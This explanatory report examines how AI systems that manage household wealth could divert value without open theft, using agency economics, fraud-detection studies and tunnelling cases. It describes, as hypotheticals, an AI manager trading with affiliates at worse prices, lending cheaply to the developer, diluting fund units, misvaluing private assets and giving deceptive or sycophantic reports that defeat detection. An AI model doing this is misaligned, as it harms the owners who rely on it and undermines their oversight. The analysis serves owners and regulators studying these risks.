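# How AI managers could divert the assets of owners who cannot check their work

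## Owners, managers and the ways a manager can fail

An AI manager is an AI system that decides what happens to someone else's assets. Such systems already place trades for retail investors, and some writers on the economics of advanced AI expect people to live mainly on capital that AI manages for them. An AI manager could take the owner's money outright. Value could also pass steadily from the owner to the manager, or to someone the manager favours, through dealings that all look normal, without the owner ever learning of it.

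A household with $1 million and no wages might give the whole sum to an AI system to manage. The system trades securities, negotiates with banks and insurers, and hires other AI agents for work it does not do itself, such as tax filing or research on small companies. It also writes the quarterly report from which the household learns the results. Nobody in the household could do this work or follow it trade by trade. They read the report, see a somewhat larger balance than last time, and accept it.

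The household is the owner and the AI system is the manager. The developer is the company that trains the system, updates it and charges for it. The trading partners on the other side of each deal are brokers, funds, insurers and, increasingly, other people's AI agents. Economists would call the household the principal and the manager its agent, while a trust lawyer would call them the beneficiary and the trustee. In computing, an AI agent is any AI system that takes actions rather than only answering questions, whoever it acts for. The manager is an agent in both the economic and the computing sense.

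The household's instructions and limits make up the mandate. It might be a page telling the manager to grow the money, keep a year's spending in cash and not borrow. That leaves nearly everything open, and a longer page would not settle much more. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, compare this problem to an incomplete contract. No principal can write down in advance what the agent should do in every situation, so the agent fills the gaps. In the comparison, the AI's designer is the principal and the contract is the reward used in training. Current training methods leave the resulting goals opaque, so Hadfield and Koh write of AI agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The household is further removed from those goals than the designer, because it added its page after the designer had chosen the rewards.

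A hidden action is something the manager does that the owner cannot observe. Suppose two brokers quote prices for the same bond and the manager takes the worse one. The household sees a purchase at a plausible price and doesn't know about the other offer. Agency cost is everything the owner loses by relying on a manager whose interests differ from its own, including the cost of checking. If the household paid an auditor $3,000 a year and still lost $2,000 a year through the manager, its agency cost would be $5,000 a year.

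The law has long dealt with people in the household's position by requiring fiduciaries, such as trustees and company directors, to act for another's benefit and not their own. Whether an AI manager or its developer would count as a fiduciary is unsettled.

How far the economics of agency applies to machines is also unsettled. Much of it concerns people's reluctance to work. Hadfield and Koh point out that designers can ostensibly give AI agents reward functions that rule out shirking, which would make monitoring unnecessary. If they are right, the household might lose less through its AI manager than through a human adviser, who has personal expenses and would prefer leisure to work. This is a serious possibility, and the case for calm about AI managers starts from it. But laziness is only one reason a manager's actions can diverge from the owner's interests. A manager that never shirks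 may still work toward a slightly wrong goal, and Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents might find ways to cheat that humans cannot detect.

### Why people expect to live on capital

The expectation that ordinary households will end up like the one above rests on an argument about labour. Investors now struggle to hire talented people, who are rare, often hard to identify, and in many cases have ambitions that no salary will change. Once AI systems do mental and physical work better and more cheaply than humans, anyone who can pay for the computing can have another copy of the best worker. Households then lose wages as a source of income and are left with any payments from the state and the return on capital, which includes factories, data centres and software as well as the money to buy them.

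An essay on the blog No Set Gauge worked out the consequences. A reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarises the essay's argument. AI takes over all labour, including founding companies, so nobody can rise by working. Everyone has access to about equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone earns the same rate of return. Existing fortunes therefore all grow at the same pace, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when the change came. In the essay's best case, the result resembles a richer, more unequal and very static Norway, with AI in place of oil.

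Alexander also uses deliberately extreme numbers to illustrate how much would depend on investing. If returns in the first years were about a thousandfold a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, a person who invested half of it would have $25 million at the start of the second year, while a neighbour who spent everything would have only the next $50,000. At anything close to that pace, no human could choose the investments, so the saver's whole advantage would depend on an AI manager.

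Alexander's summary states the premise that advisers are equally good, but the essay itself does not. The essay grants that holders of money may be unable to judge AI talent, and answers that the best systems can at least be copied. Copying makes equal skill plausible, but it does not make the systems loyal to the people who use them. If every household rents the same model and the model slightly favours its developer, all households lose the same proportion of their wealth. Their ranking stays fixed, as the argument predicts, but their combined share of wealth shrinks. If the developer instead gives large clients a more faithful version than small ones, the ranking changes too. Two households that each started with $1 million would end up with different amounts if one lost half a percentage point more each year to its manager, even though neither had made a worse choice.

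There are good reasons to doubt the forecast as a whole, and Alexander lists several. Superintelligent systems might overturn property relations so thoroughly that old fortunes mean nothing. There might be little left worth buying. Governments might tax wealth heavily enough to push the rate of return below the rate of growth, which would eventually level fortunes, and he finds government intervention "pretty likely". The first two possibilities would make the loyalty of managers unimportant, or at least much less important. Taxation would not, because a state that collected the wealth would also need someone to run it, and the treasury would then stand where the household stands. (Others doubt that legal ownership would preserve human control at all, which is a larger worry than a disloyal manager.)

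*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study commissioned by the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives mundane reasons to expect more delegation, even for readers who don't accept the full forecast. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and about £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. An AI manager that only moved idle savings to a better account would leave many people better off, even if it kept something for itself. One in five UK adults already say they are open to AI making decisions for them, with demand strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments.

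### How far AI agents handle money in 2026

Mills classifies delegation to AI by the role left to the human. At the first level, the human is an operator who uses AI as a tool. At the second, the human is a collaborator who plans and acts together with it. At the third, AI compares options and makes recommendations, but the human decides. At the fourth, AI prepares actions for the human to approve. At the fifth, the human is an observer who watches the results while AI acts continuously within agreed limits. The household with $1 million is an observer, but it can't monitor the results very well. Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous, and warns that accountability gets harder to trace as autonomy increases.

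Retail trading platforms are quickly opening to AI agents. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in late September that Robinhood, an American brokerage, was giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models. A customer can type an order to buy $200 of Ford stock, or set up a standing strategy that runs overnight. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for an earlier, more technical version that they connect to their own agent, and agents of various kinds were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) describes similar access at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Scalable Capital, a German broker.

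These agents differ from older robo-advisers, which ran a customer's questionnaire answers through a fixed model and periodically rebalanced a set of funds. An agent told to cut exposure after a dramatic rise in volatility must decide what counts as dramatic. According to The News International, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has warned that agents may go beyond what the user intended and that their multistep reasoning is hard to audit.

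For now, the money at stake is kept separate from the owner's other assets. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, its guide for customers who connect their own agents, an agent can read the details of all of a customer's accounts but can trade in only one, opened for that purpose. The customer can require approval for each trade or waive it. The company warns that agentic strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and in the same disclosures makes the customer responsible for monitoring them. That is tolerable for a few hundred dollars the customer can afford to lose, but it would be a strange rule for a household's entire wealth, because the customer is the party least able to supervise the agent.

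Professional advisers are moving the same way, but more hesitantly. *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, 2026) describes American investment advisers shifting from using AI for drafting to letting it act. Lisa Salvi of the brokerage Schwab urged firms to settle permissions and human review before letting such systems access client data.

Who is responsible for the agent's conduct depends on the country and is not fully clear in Britain. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports British guidance under which a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible whether they built the AI system or bought it. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a developer from the need for authorisation.

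In the United States, according to Roberts, Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that acting on the agent's suggestions resembles asking the internet or a friend. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, treats as an open question whether a fully autonomous system that recommends or makes trades gives "investment advice" under the Investment Advisers Act, the source of American advisers' fiduciary duties. It also reads Robinhood's terms as suggesting that users are responsible even for the AI's legal violations. By contrast, Hadfield and Koh note that under ordinary agency law, principals are liable only for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for its view, and Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*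 quotes them naming "the accountability of AI developers" as one of their concerns.

### Four kinds of loss

Suppose the household's $1 million earns 4% in a year when a competent and loyal manager would have earned 5%. The household earns $40,000 instead of $50,000. The $10,000 shortfall could have several causes.

The manager may have made an honest error, such as misjudging interest rates and buying the wrong bonds. Such errors cost money but do not consistently favour anyone over many decisions. Hadfield and Koh use a similar test for AI agents that shop for consumers. In a large market, prices still reflect what people want so long as the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Problems arise when the agents systematically favour certain marketplaces or a third party manipulates them. Copies of one system may all make the same honest mistake at once, so even losses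 that are disastrous for many investors are not in themselves evidence of disloyalty. Hadfield and Koh's chapter cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which about $1 trillion of market value vanished within 15 minutes and automated trading probably made matters worse.

Open seizure is the opposite extreme. The manager sends the $1 million to an account that the household cannot reach, or it stops obeying instructions altogether. The household, its bank and the police all know that something terrible has happened, though they may be unable to do anything about it. Most stories of AI takeover describe this kind of failure, and some of the safeguards now in use are meant to prevent it. The News International describes a block on withdrawals as one of the emerging standards for trading agents. Such a block stops a manager from making off with the balance, but it does not restrict which bonds the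 manager buys, from whom, or at what price.

Self-dealing is the use of control over the owner's assets to benefit the manager or someone the manager favours. The household's manager might send every trade through a broker that belongs to the developer and charges slightly more than its rivals. It might also buy far more research than a $1 million portfolio needs from other agents that run on the developer's models. The AI system need not want money for itself, since the gain can go to the developer, a trading partner or other copies of the same system. Two examples show how firms could gain from a slightly biased agent, though neither shows that anyone is cheating. Roberts reports that Robinhood plans to charge for most of its agents by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, so a wordier agent would cost customers more. Mills expects that whoever controls the AI layer between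 consumers and financial firms may influence which products consumers see and where value ends up.

Drift is a gradual widening of the gap between what the manager pursues and what the owner would want, with or without intent. For example, the household might praise steady reports, and the manager might come to prefer assets whose prices move little on paper, whatever they are really worth. Or the developer might update the system four times a year, with each version interpreting the mandate a little differently. Self-dealing benefits someone on the manager's side, while drift may benefit no one. The line between them is not always sharp, because a manager may drift towards its developer's products without anybody having planned it.

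From here on, this report deals with self-dealing and drift. The leak is the share of the assets, or of the yearly return, lost to either one. In the example, it would be 1% of the assets, or a fifth of the year's return. A fee that the household knew of and accepted is not a leak, however high, because the household could have refused it.

A leak can continue for years while every institution that protects property works as it should. The household still holds title to every share and bond. Its account statement is correct to the cent, because it records what the household has and not the better price that the manager passed over. The courts would enforce the household's rights, but only after a complaint, and the household has no event to complain about. The manager has no reason to weaken these protections, because they also keep everyone else from taking the $1 million, and the leak can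 continue only while some of the assets remain.

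## Why the owner cannot tell good management from bad

A household that loses 1% of its assets a year to its manager can complain only if it notices the loss. It might notice from the returns, a review of the transactions, an audit or the manager's own reports, or someone else might tell it. All of these catch some misconduct, and a manager that took 10% a year would probably be caught soon, but a loss of 1% is much harder to detect.

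### Judging by results

Every household already has one piece of evidence, its return. In the earlier example, the assets earned 4% instead of 5%. To notice the missing percentage point, the household needs a fair benchmark, a published return that a competent and loyal manager with the same mandate would match on average. Even an honest manager beats this benchmark in some years and falls behind it in others. Let s be the standard deviation of these yearly differences (roughly, their typical size) and d the yearly shortfall that the leak causes.

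Over several years, good and bad luck partly cancel. The average luck over T years has a standard deviation of s/√T, which shrinks as time passes, while the average shortfall stays at d. The household can take the shortfall seriously once d is z times as large as the luck that remains, where z expresses how confident it wants to be. Setting d = z × s/√T and solving for T gives the number of years it must wait:

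T = (z × s / d)²

A common choice is z = 2, at which an honest manager would look this bad by luck about 2% of the time. With d = 1% and s = 5%, the wait is (2 × 5 / 1)², or 100 years. If the account follows its benchmark more closely, with s = 2%, the wait is 16 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because after 100 years the measured shortfall is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so the household has only an even chance of having its proof. Raising that chance to about 84% means replacing the 2 in the formula with 3, which lengthens the wait to 225 years. Checking the balance more often doesn't shorten the wait, because a month's shortfall is a twelfth of a year's, while the random variation is smaller only by a factor of the square root of twelve.

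Larger leaks are easier to detect, which limits how much a manager can take. With s = 5%, a leak of 10% a year shows up in one year, a leak of 5% in four, and a leak of 0.5% in 400. A household also doesn't have to be nearly certain before it changes managers. At z = 1 it would wait 25 years to act on the 1% leak, but it would also dismiss about one honest manager in six.

All this assumes that the leak is constant, that luck in one year is independent of luck in the next, and that the household knows s. Above all, it assumes that a fair benchmark exists. Shares in large listed companies have one, because anyone can look up the return of a cheap index fund. A household that confined its manager to such funds might have an s of 0.5%, and would then detect a 1% leak in about a year. This is the best reason to think the problem is manageable, but a household with so narrow a mandate would hardly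 need a very capable manager. If the manager can also buy private companies, make loans and negotiate insurance, there is no published figure for what a loyal manager would have earned.

Comparing returns with the neighbours' is a poor check on the manager. If they rent the same model and it diverts the same share of their assets, the comparison shows no shortfall. A manager could also hide the diversion of 1% by taking extra risk that earns 1% more on average. The account would then match its benchmark, but the household would bear the extra risk for no extra return.

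A regulator that could see many accounts could tell good management from bad sooner than any single household. If luck were independent across 100 households, pooling their records would cut the wait from 100 years to one. But copies of one model tend to hold similar assets, so much of their luck is shared and pooling helps less. The regulator would also need a fair benchmark.

### Inspecting transactions

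The household could set the returns aside and look at what the manager did. Suppose a share f of all transactions is improper, and a checker who looks at an improper one recognises it with probability q. A transaction picked at random then exposes the manager with probability fq. The chance that n such checks all find nothing is (1 − fq)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one improper transaction is

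P = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

If 1% of transactions are improper and a checker examines 300, a checker who recognises every improper transaction has a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is why auditors can work from samples. A checker who recognises only one in twenty improper transactions has a 14% chance, and would have to examine about 6,000 transactions to reach 95%.

The 14% is probably too high, because the formula treats each improper transaction as a separate chance to catch the manager. Someone who doesn't understand how a certain kind of contract can favour the other side will miss every example of it. Suppose instead that the checker has a one in twenty chance of understanding the manager's method, and would recognise every case if they did. Then the chance of catching the manager is at most 5%, even if the checker reads every transaction.

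False alarms make the problem worse. If the unskilled checker also flags 2% of proper transactions as improper, the sample of 300 will produce about six false accusations and, on average, 0.15 correct ones. The manager will have a good explanation for each of the six, and the household will learn to stop questioning transactions.

Moreover, some improper transactions contain no sign that they are improper. When the manager accepts the worse of two quotes for a bond, the only evidence is the quote it rejected. If nobody kept that quote, q is close to zero even for an expert.

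### Services the buyer cannot judge

People already pay for plenty of work that they can't evaluate. Economists call clothes a search good, because a buyer can judge them before paying, and wine an experience good, because a buyer can judge it only after drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after the purchase. Car repair is the usual example. The mechanic both diagnoses the problem and sells the repair, and a customer whose car now works cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

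*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of this literature, distinguishes three ways such a seller can cheat. Undertreatment is doing too little, overtreatment is doing more than the customer needs, and overcharging is billing for work the seller didn't do. An asset manager can do all three. It can accept the first price it is offered, order research that is no use for a $1 million portfolio, or pay another agent for a valuation that agent never carried out.

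There is some evidence that sellers take advantage of buyers who know less than they do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person is a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite an American survey in which more than half of car repairs were judged unnecessary. The Swiss difference may instead arise because doctors are healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

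Yet these markets function, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that under certain conditions sellers will choose prices that leave them no reason to cheat. Customers must be alike, they must find it too costly to take the job elsewhere after a diagnosis, and either they must be able to verify which service the seller performed or the law must protect them from receiving too little. If a customer asks to see the replaced parts, a garage can't bill for parts it never fitted, but it may fit parts the car didn't need. A garage paid only if the car runs has to fix the car, but it may bill for a bigger repair than it made.

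Every model of credence goods that the survey covers assumes that somebody can verify either the service or its result. A household with an AI manager cannot confidently verify either. It cannot inspect the manager's search for a better price the way a driver can inspect an old brake pad. A driver whose car will not start knows that the garage failed, but a household that earns a 4% return cannot tell whether the manager did well, because luck alone could explain the return. A court would have the same difficulty, so making the manager liable for poor work would do little to protect the household.

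### Paying for an audit

Most owners of companies don't watch what happens inside them. Lenders usually leave a borrower alone until it misses a payment. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, explained why this can be sensible. In the model, one person has a project with an uncertain return, which only that person sees. The other can learn it only through verification, such as an audit, which uses up resources. Townsend asked when the two would agree to verify and what they would agree to pay.

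The best simple arrangement is a fixed payment in good years and an audit in bad ones. The manager could promise the household $40,000 a year, and the household would audit it only when it reported that it couldn't pay. A manager that invented a bad year would trigger an audit that exposed the lie, so it would have no reason to lie. In good years the household would need to check only that the money had arrived. Townsend also shows that random audits can be even better for both sides. If this worked for AI managers, the long waits and large samples described above would hardly matter.

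It works in the model because verification makes the return known "without error". An auditor who costs $3,000 a year can confirm that the household's bonds exist and that the manager paid the stated prices, but may be no better able than the household to judge whether a loyal manager would have bought those bonds. The household could hire another AI system to check, but it would then have the problem of trusting that system. The model also leaves out hidden action. It treats the project's return as a matter of chance, whereas a manager's choices help determine the return.

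Both people in the model also know beforehand how likely each return is. A household that believes capital earns about 5% would consider a promise of $40,000 a year on $1 million fair. If AI-managed capital could earn 20%, the manager's side could pay the $40,000 on time every year and keep the other $160,000, and no bad year would set off an audit. Townsend mentions imperfect verification and unknown odds as possible extensions of the model, but both are normal for an owner who understands far less than the manager.

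### Records that the manager keeps

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran a Ponzi scheme, using money from new clients to pay the withdrawals of old ones. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* put the fraud at $65 billion. Clients received statements showing steady gains from trades that never took place. According to *The Madoff Case*, an online book, the genuine brokerage occupied two floors of a Manhattan tower, while a few clerks and one programmer ran the advisory business behind a locked door on the floor below.

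The steadiness of Madoff's reported gains mattered as much as their size. The formula for judging results estimates noise from the reported returns, so a manager who writes the reports can choose how noisy the returns appear. Statements that beat the benchmark by 1% a year with a standard deviation (s) of only 0.5% would pass the test at z = 2 after a single year. A client who ran this test on Madoff's statements would therefore have trusted him sooner than one who didn't.

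Some people did see through Bernard Madoff's fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, received complaints at least six times in nearly a decade, according to ABA Journal. The SEC's inspector general examined the failure in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) quotes the conclusion that the agency had "more than ample information in the form of detailed and substantive complaints" to justify a thorough examination. The SEC had legal powers to inspect but failed to follow up the signs of fraud. This is a reason for owners to doubt that inspectors will protect them, but it does not show that better inspectors would have failed.

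A leak passes two checks that would expose a fraud like Madoff's. The first is to ask an independent firm what the client owns. Madoff's clients could not do this because he kept both the assets and the records, but when an outside firm holds a household's shares, one enquiry is enough to expose an invented holding. The second is to withdraw money. A Ponzi scheme collapses when too many clients do this at once, as Madoff's did in December 2008. When a manager diverts 1% a year, neither check reveals it, because the holdings are real and the household can withdraw every dollar that remains.

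A manager can influence its reported returns without inventing trades if it holds assets that have no market price. For example, if it owns part of a private company on the household's behalf, the manager itself may have to estimate the stake's value every quarter. The outside firm can confirm that the stake exists, but the reported return still depends partly on the value the manager chose. Legal duties to keep accounts give the household a right to see the estimate, but not the knowledge to dispute it.

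### How much misconduct goes unnoticed

Nobody can count undetected fraud directly, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it indirectly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in scandal in 2001. Andersen collapsed soon after, so its former clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reason to look for fraud, and journalists and investors betting on falling share prices were looking too.

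Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that misconduct was equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed all of it there. Under those assumptions, if misconduct came to light at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the other companies, ordinary scrutiny was catching only a third of the companies with misconduct.

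The best estimate is that ordinary scrutiny detects 33% of corporate fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Separate measures range from 29%, for fraud that auditors uncovered, to 52%, for cases in which the SEC took action. The 29% figure is based on just 21 cases. Using the 33% estimate, Dyck and colleagues calculate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of American listed shares a year.

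"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since companies settle these cases before a court rules on intent. The first assumption looks sound, because Andersen's clients had shown no more signs of manipulation than other companies beforehand, and the two groups were again much alike in 2004–2006, after the scrutiny had faded. The second is almost certainly too strong, because even determined auditors miss some fraud. That makes the true detection rate lower than the estimate.

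Professional auditors and analysts examined these companies, and lawyers were looking for reasons to sue them. In companies with less than $750 million in assets, the estimated detection rate for securities fraud fell from 47% to 29%. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to the smaller rewards for lawyers who bring a case. A lawyer would gain far less from representing a household losing $10,000 a year than from any of these cases.

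Detected frauds have usually gone on for months before anyone notices them. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 investigated cases of people defrauding the organisation they worked for. The median case lasted 12 months before detection, with a median of 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for those by owners and executives. An AI manager that controls a whole portfolio is in a position more like an executive's. One case in twenty lasted more than five years, and the median loss in those cases was $1.115 million, compared with $40,000 for frauds caught within six months. These figures leave out frauds that were never detected.

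Actively searching for fraud seems to help. ACFE found that methods such as surveillance and automated monitoring uncovered fraud up to four times faster than passive ones such as a call from the police, though organisations that search actively may differ in other ways. Tips uncovered 43% of frauds, more than any other method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest came from customers and suppliers.

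### Where an AI manager differs

An AI manager has no colleagues who might see it doctoring an invoice. Of the human fraudsters in the ACFE cases, 84% had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. The signs linked to the largest losses, by ACFE's figures, include refusing to take holidays and being unusually close to a supplier or customer. An AI system never stops working, so the first sign can't reveal fraud. The household could notice that one broker gets all its trades, which is roughly equivalent to the second sign, but this would help only if it knew that other brokers would have charged less. Suppliers might still send tips, but they have little reason to if they are also AI agents and gain from the arrangement.

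Volume is another difference. Suppose the household's manager makes 200 transactions on each of 250 trading days, or 50,000 a year. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to check them all, or about four years of full-time work. A sample of 300 would cover only 0.6% of them, but the sampling formula depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the total, so volume alone would not stop a competent checker. However, a single $10,000 leak can now be split into 50,000 losses of 20 cents, each far smaller than the ordinary variation in prices. Speed adds to the problem, because a household that reads a quarterly report learns of a bad pattern only after some 12,500 transactions.

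The assets may also be unfamiliar. If most business takes place between AI systems, the household may come to own contracts for computing capacity or shares in companies that no human runs. Human experts in such assets would be rare and the price histories short, so the benchmark would be less reliable and the checker's q lower. This forecast could be wrong, since standard contracts and public prices might spread if AI systems find them cheaper to use. A household could also own only assets that it can compare with a published price, and accept a lower return in exchange for being able to check.

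The manager also writes the owner's report. A human adviser chooses what to put in a client letter too, but an AI manager can write a different letter for every household and answer questions at any hour. Gabison and Xian's (2025) legal and technical analysis of AI agents, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, lists tendencies in language models that weaken an owner's supervision. One is sycophancy, or giving the answer the reader would like instead of a better one. Another is deception, which widens the gap between what the agent knows and what the owner knows. A household that asks why its return was low may therefore get an explanation that satisfies it but isn't the real reason.

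An AI manager should be easier to check than a person in one respect, because its developer can store every message it sends and every step it takes, and can run it again on the same problem. But Gabison and Xian point out that monitoring requires the owner to understand what the agent is doing as well as observe it, and a complete log only helps with observing. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier AI systems are weakening. The developer would also usually hold the logs, and it may be the party that gains when assets are diverted.

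## How a manager can take value without open theft

Like an AI manager, someone who controls a company but owns only part of it decides what happens to wealth that belongs largely to other people, who see little of what is done with it. Economists call it tunnelling when the people in control move assets or profits out of the company for their own benefit, usually through transactions that look ordinary. The word first described what happened to minority shareholders in the Czech Republic, who owned part of a company but could not outvote whoever ran it.

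*Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) discusses court cases from France, Italy, Belgium and Germany in which minority shareholders noticed such dealings and complained. Most of the shareholders lost. Johnson and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate how judges reason, so the cases do not show how common tunnelling is. They do describe the methods in detail, and an AI manager could use nearly all of those methods.

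### Trading with affiliates

A manager can divert value by trading with an affiliate, which is a business with ties to the manager's side, such as a broker that the developer owns. When the manager buys or sells something for the owner, it chooses the affiliate as the other party and agrees to a somewhat worse price than an outsider would have offered. The goods or securities are real and the payment matches the invoice, but the affiliate keeps the difference between the two prices.

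Sarcem, a Swiss machinery maker, owned 51% of Marcilli, an Italian one. The two shareholders who owned the rest alleged that Sarcem forced Marcilli to export only through Sarcem, resold the machines at too high a markup, paid late, and overcharged for services such as a place at trade fairs. An Italian court declined even to appoint an investigator. It held that Sarcem's influence fitted a policy for the whole group of companies. It also held that conflict-of-interest rules covered formal votes of boards and shareholders but not day-to-day business, which is nearly all that an AI manager does.

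Suppose a household has $1 million, and each year the manager trades half of it with affiliates at prices 2% worse than fair. The household loses $10,000 in the first year, or 1% of its assets. If each trade is worth $5,000, that loss is spread over 100 trades, at $100 each. To the household, these look like the ordinary purchases and sales it hired the manager to make.

The owner's loss is the amount traded multiplied by the gap in price, and the manager chooses both. Trading the whole portfolio four times a year at prices only 0.25% worse would also cost the owner $10,000. A 2% gap on shares in a large listed company would stand out, because anyone can look up what the shares sold for at that minute. On a private loan, an insurance policy or a bond that seldom trades, honest dealers may well disagree about the price by more than 2%.

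Lending to an affiliate works the same way, with the interest rate as the bad price. *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2002) gives the example of Kalyani Steels, an Indian company that had put more than two-thirds of its net worth into other companies in its group and earned less than 1% on it. *Tunneling through intercorporate loans* (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2009) documents how controlling shareholders in China used loans to take billions of renminbi from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. The household's manager might lend $200,000 of spare cash to a subsidiary of the developer at 1% when a similar borrower would have paid 4%, which costs the household $6,000 a year. If the subsidiary cannot repay, the loss could be far larger, but the account statement might list the loan at its full value until it falls due.

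Outside investors do react to loans of this kind. He, Lu and Ongena, in *Who gains from credit granted between firms?*, studied announcements of 719 loans between Chinese companies from 2005 to 2012, and found that on average the lender's share price fell and the borrower's rose. Investors may have suspected that the lender was giving money away, or they may only have concluded that it had no better use for the money. Either way, the lender's shareholders could see the price fall, whereas the household gets no such warning about its manager because outsiders don't trade stakes in its account.

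### Looking for the missing profit

Lawsuits reveal only the tunnelling that somebody noticed. Bertrand and colleagues tried to measure the rest in Indian business groups, where one family controls several separately traded companies but owns a much larger share of some than of others. Suppose a family owns 10% of a steel company and 60% of a cement company. The family's share of a 100-rupee profit is 10 rupees at the steel company and 60 at the cement company, so the family gains 50 rupees by moving that profit from the steel company to the cement company.

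Bertrand and colleagues could not observe such transfers, so they looked for missing profit. They used each industry's average return to predict how much more its companies should earn in a good year, and applied this method to 18,600 yearly company records from 1989 to 1999. For each extra rupee of predicted profit, independent companies reported 1.05 rupees more profit, but group companies reported only about 0.75 rupees more.

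The shortfall also depended on the size of the family's stake in each company. Bertrand and colleagues estimated this from the directors' shareholdings, because families usually fill these boards with relatives and friends. In each group, the company with the highest estimated stake kept the whole extra rupee, while the others kept 0.63 of it. About 61% of the missing money seemed to reappear as profit elsewhere in the group. The adjustments appeared in miscellaneous and one-off items, not in ordinary operating profits.

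Ten years later, *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (Siegel and Choudhury, 2012) reversed the result. It used a larger set of more than 47,000 records for the same years, partly because the earlier version of the database had left out companies that later failed. Siegel and Choudhury also found that group companies more often made complicated products, while independent companies more often resold finished goods. When demand jumps, a manufacturer has to spend more to fill the orders, so its profit rises by less than a reseller's even if nobody takes anything. Once they allowed for this, most of the suspected groups looked honest, though they still describe a "nontrivial minority" of Indian companies as expropriating their investors.

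Higher costs explain why profit would be missing from one company, but not why it would turn up in another. For that, Siegel and Choudhury rely more on their argument that the statistical methods inflated the original estimates and made them look too precise. It would be wrong to use the 25 or 30 paise lost from each rupee as a typical rate of diversion. The dispute is also a warning to owners such as the household, which has only one manager's accounts, because economists with a decade of accounts from thousands of companies could not agree on whether insiders had taken the money.

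Whatever happened in India, the developer of an AI manager has less reason than a controlling family to leave the money alone, unless it fears losing the customer or ending up in court. A family that owns 10% of a company bears 10 rupees of the loss for every 100 it takes out. A developer owns none of the household's portfolio. If it charges a yearly fee of 0.5% of the assets, it loses 50 cents a year in fees for every $100 that its AI manager diverts.

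### Shrinking the owner's share

A manager can reduce the value of an owner's claim on a fund without removing any assets from it. Suppose the household's $1 million is in a private fund that the manager runs. The fund has 1,000 units worth $10,000 each, and the household owns 100 of them. The manager issues 250 new units to an affiliate at $8,000 each. The fund now holds $12 million divided among 1,250 units, or $9,600 a unit. The household's 100 units are now worth $960,000, a loss of $40,000.

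Investors call this dilution. According to Johnson and colleagues, it is relatively common in emerging markets such as Russia and subtler in Western Europe. Shareholders often have a right to buy new shares before outsiders can, which protects them from dilution. In one German case, a company got around that right by issuing shares for assets instead of cash.

The people in control can also buy the other owners out too cheaply. Volkswagen, which owned 75% of the carmaker Audi, bought a small shareholder's stake for 145 marks a share, a price based on Volkswagen's own valuation. Two weeks later it paid 220 marks a share for a bank's 14% stake. Germany's supreme court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint. In its view, Volkswagen owed minority shareholders no duty of loyalty and did not have to reveal that it was negotiating with the bank.

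An AI manager might both value the household's fund units and advise the household when to sell them. If the buyer were the developer or a favoured client, the manager would have the same power over the household that Volkswagen had over Audi's small shareholder. The household would also be less likely to find out if it had been underpaid, because nobody publishes the price of units in a private fund, whereas the small shareholder learned what the bank had received.

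### Opportunities, fees and favoured clients

Some losses are gains that the owner never receives. The Peronnet family controlled a French company in which an investor, SAICO, held a minority stake. The family set up a second company, which it alone owned, to buy land and borrow the money for a warehouse. The original company then rented the warehouse, and the rent repaid the loan. SAICO argued that the original company could have built the warehouse itself. A French court ruled for the family because the original company's sales had grown, which had benefited SAICO. The court did not consider whether the rent was fair.

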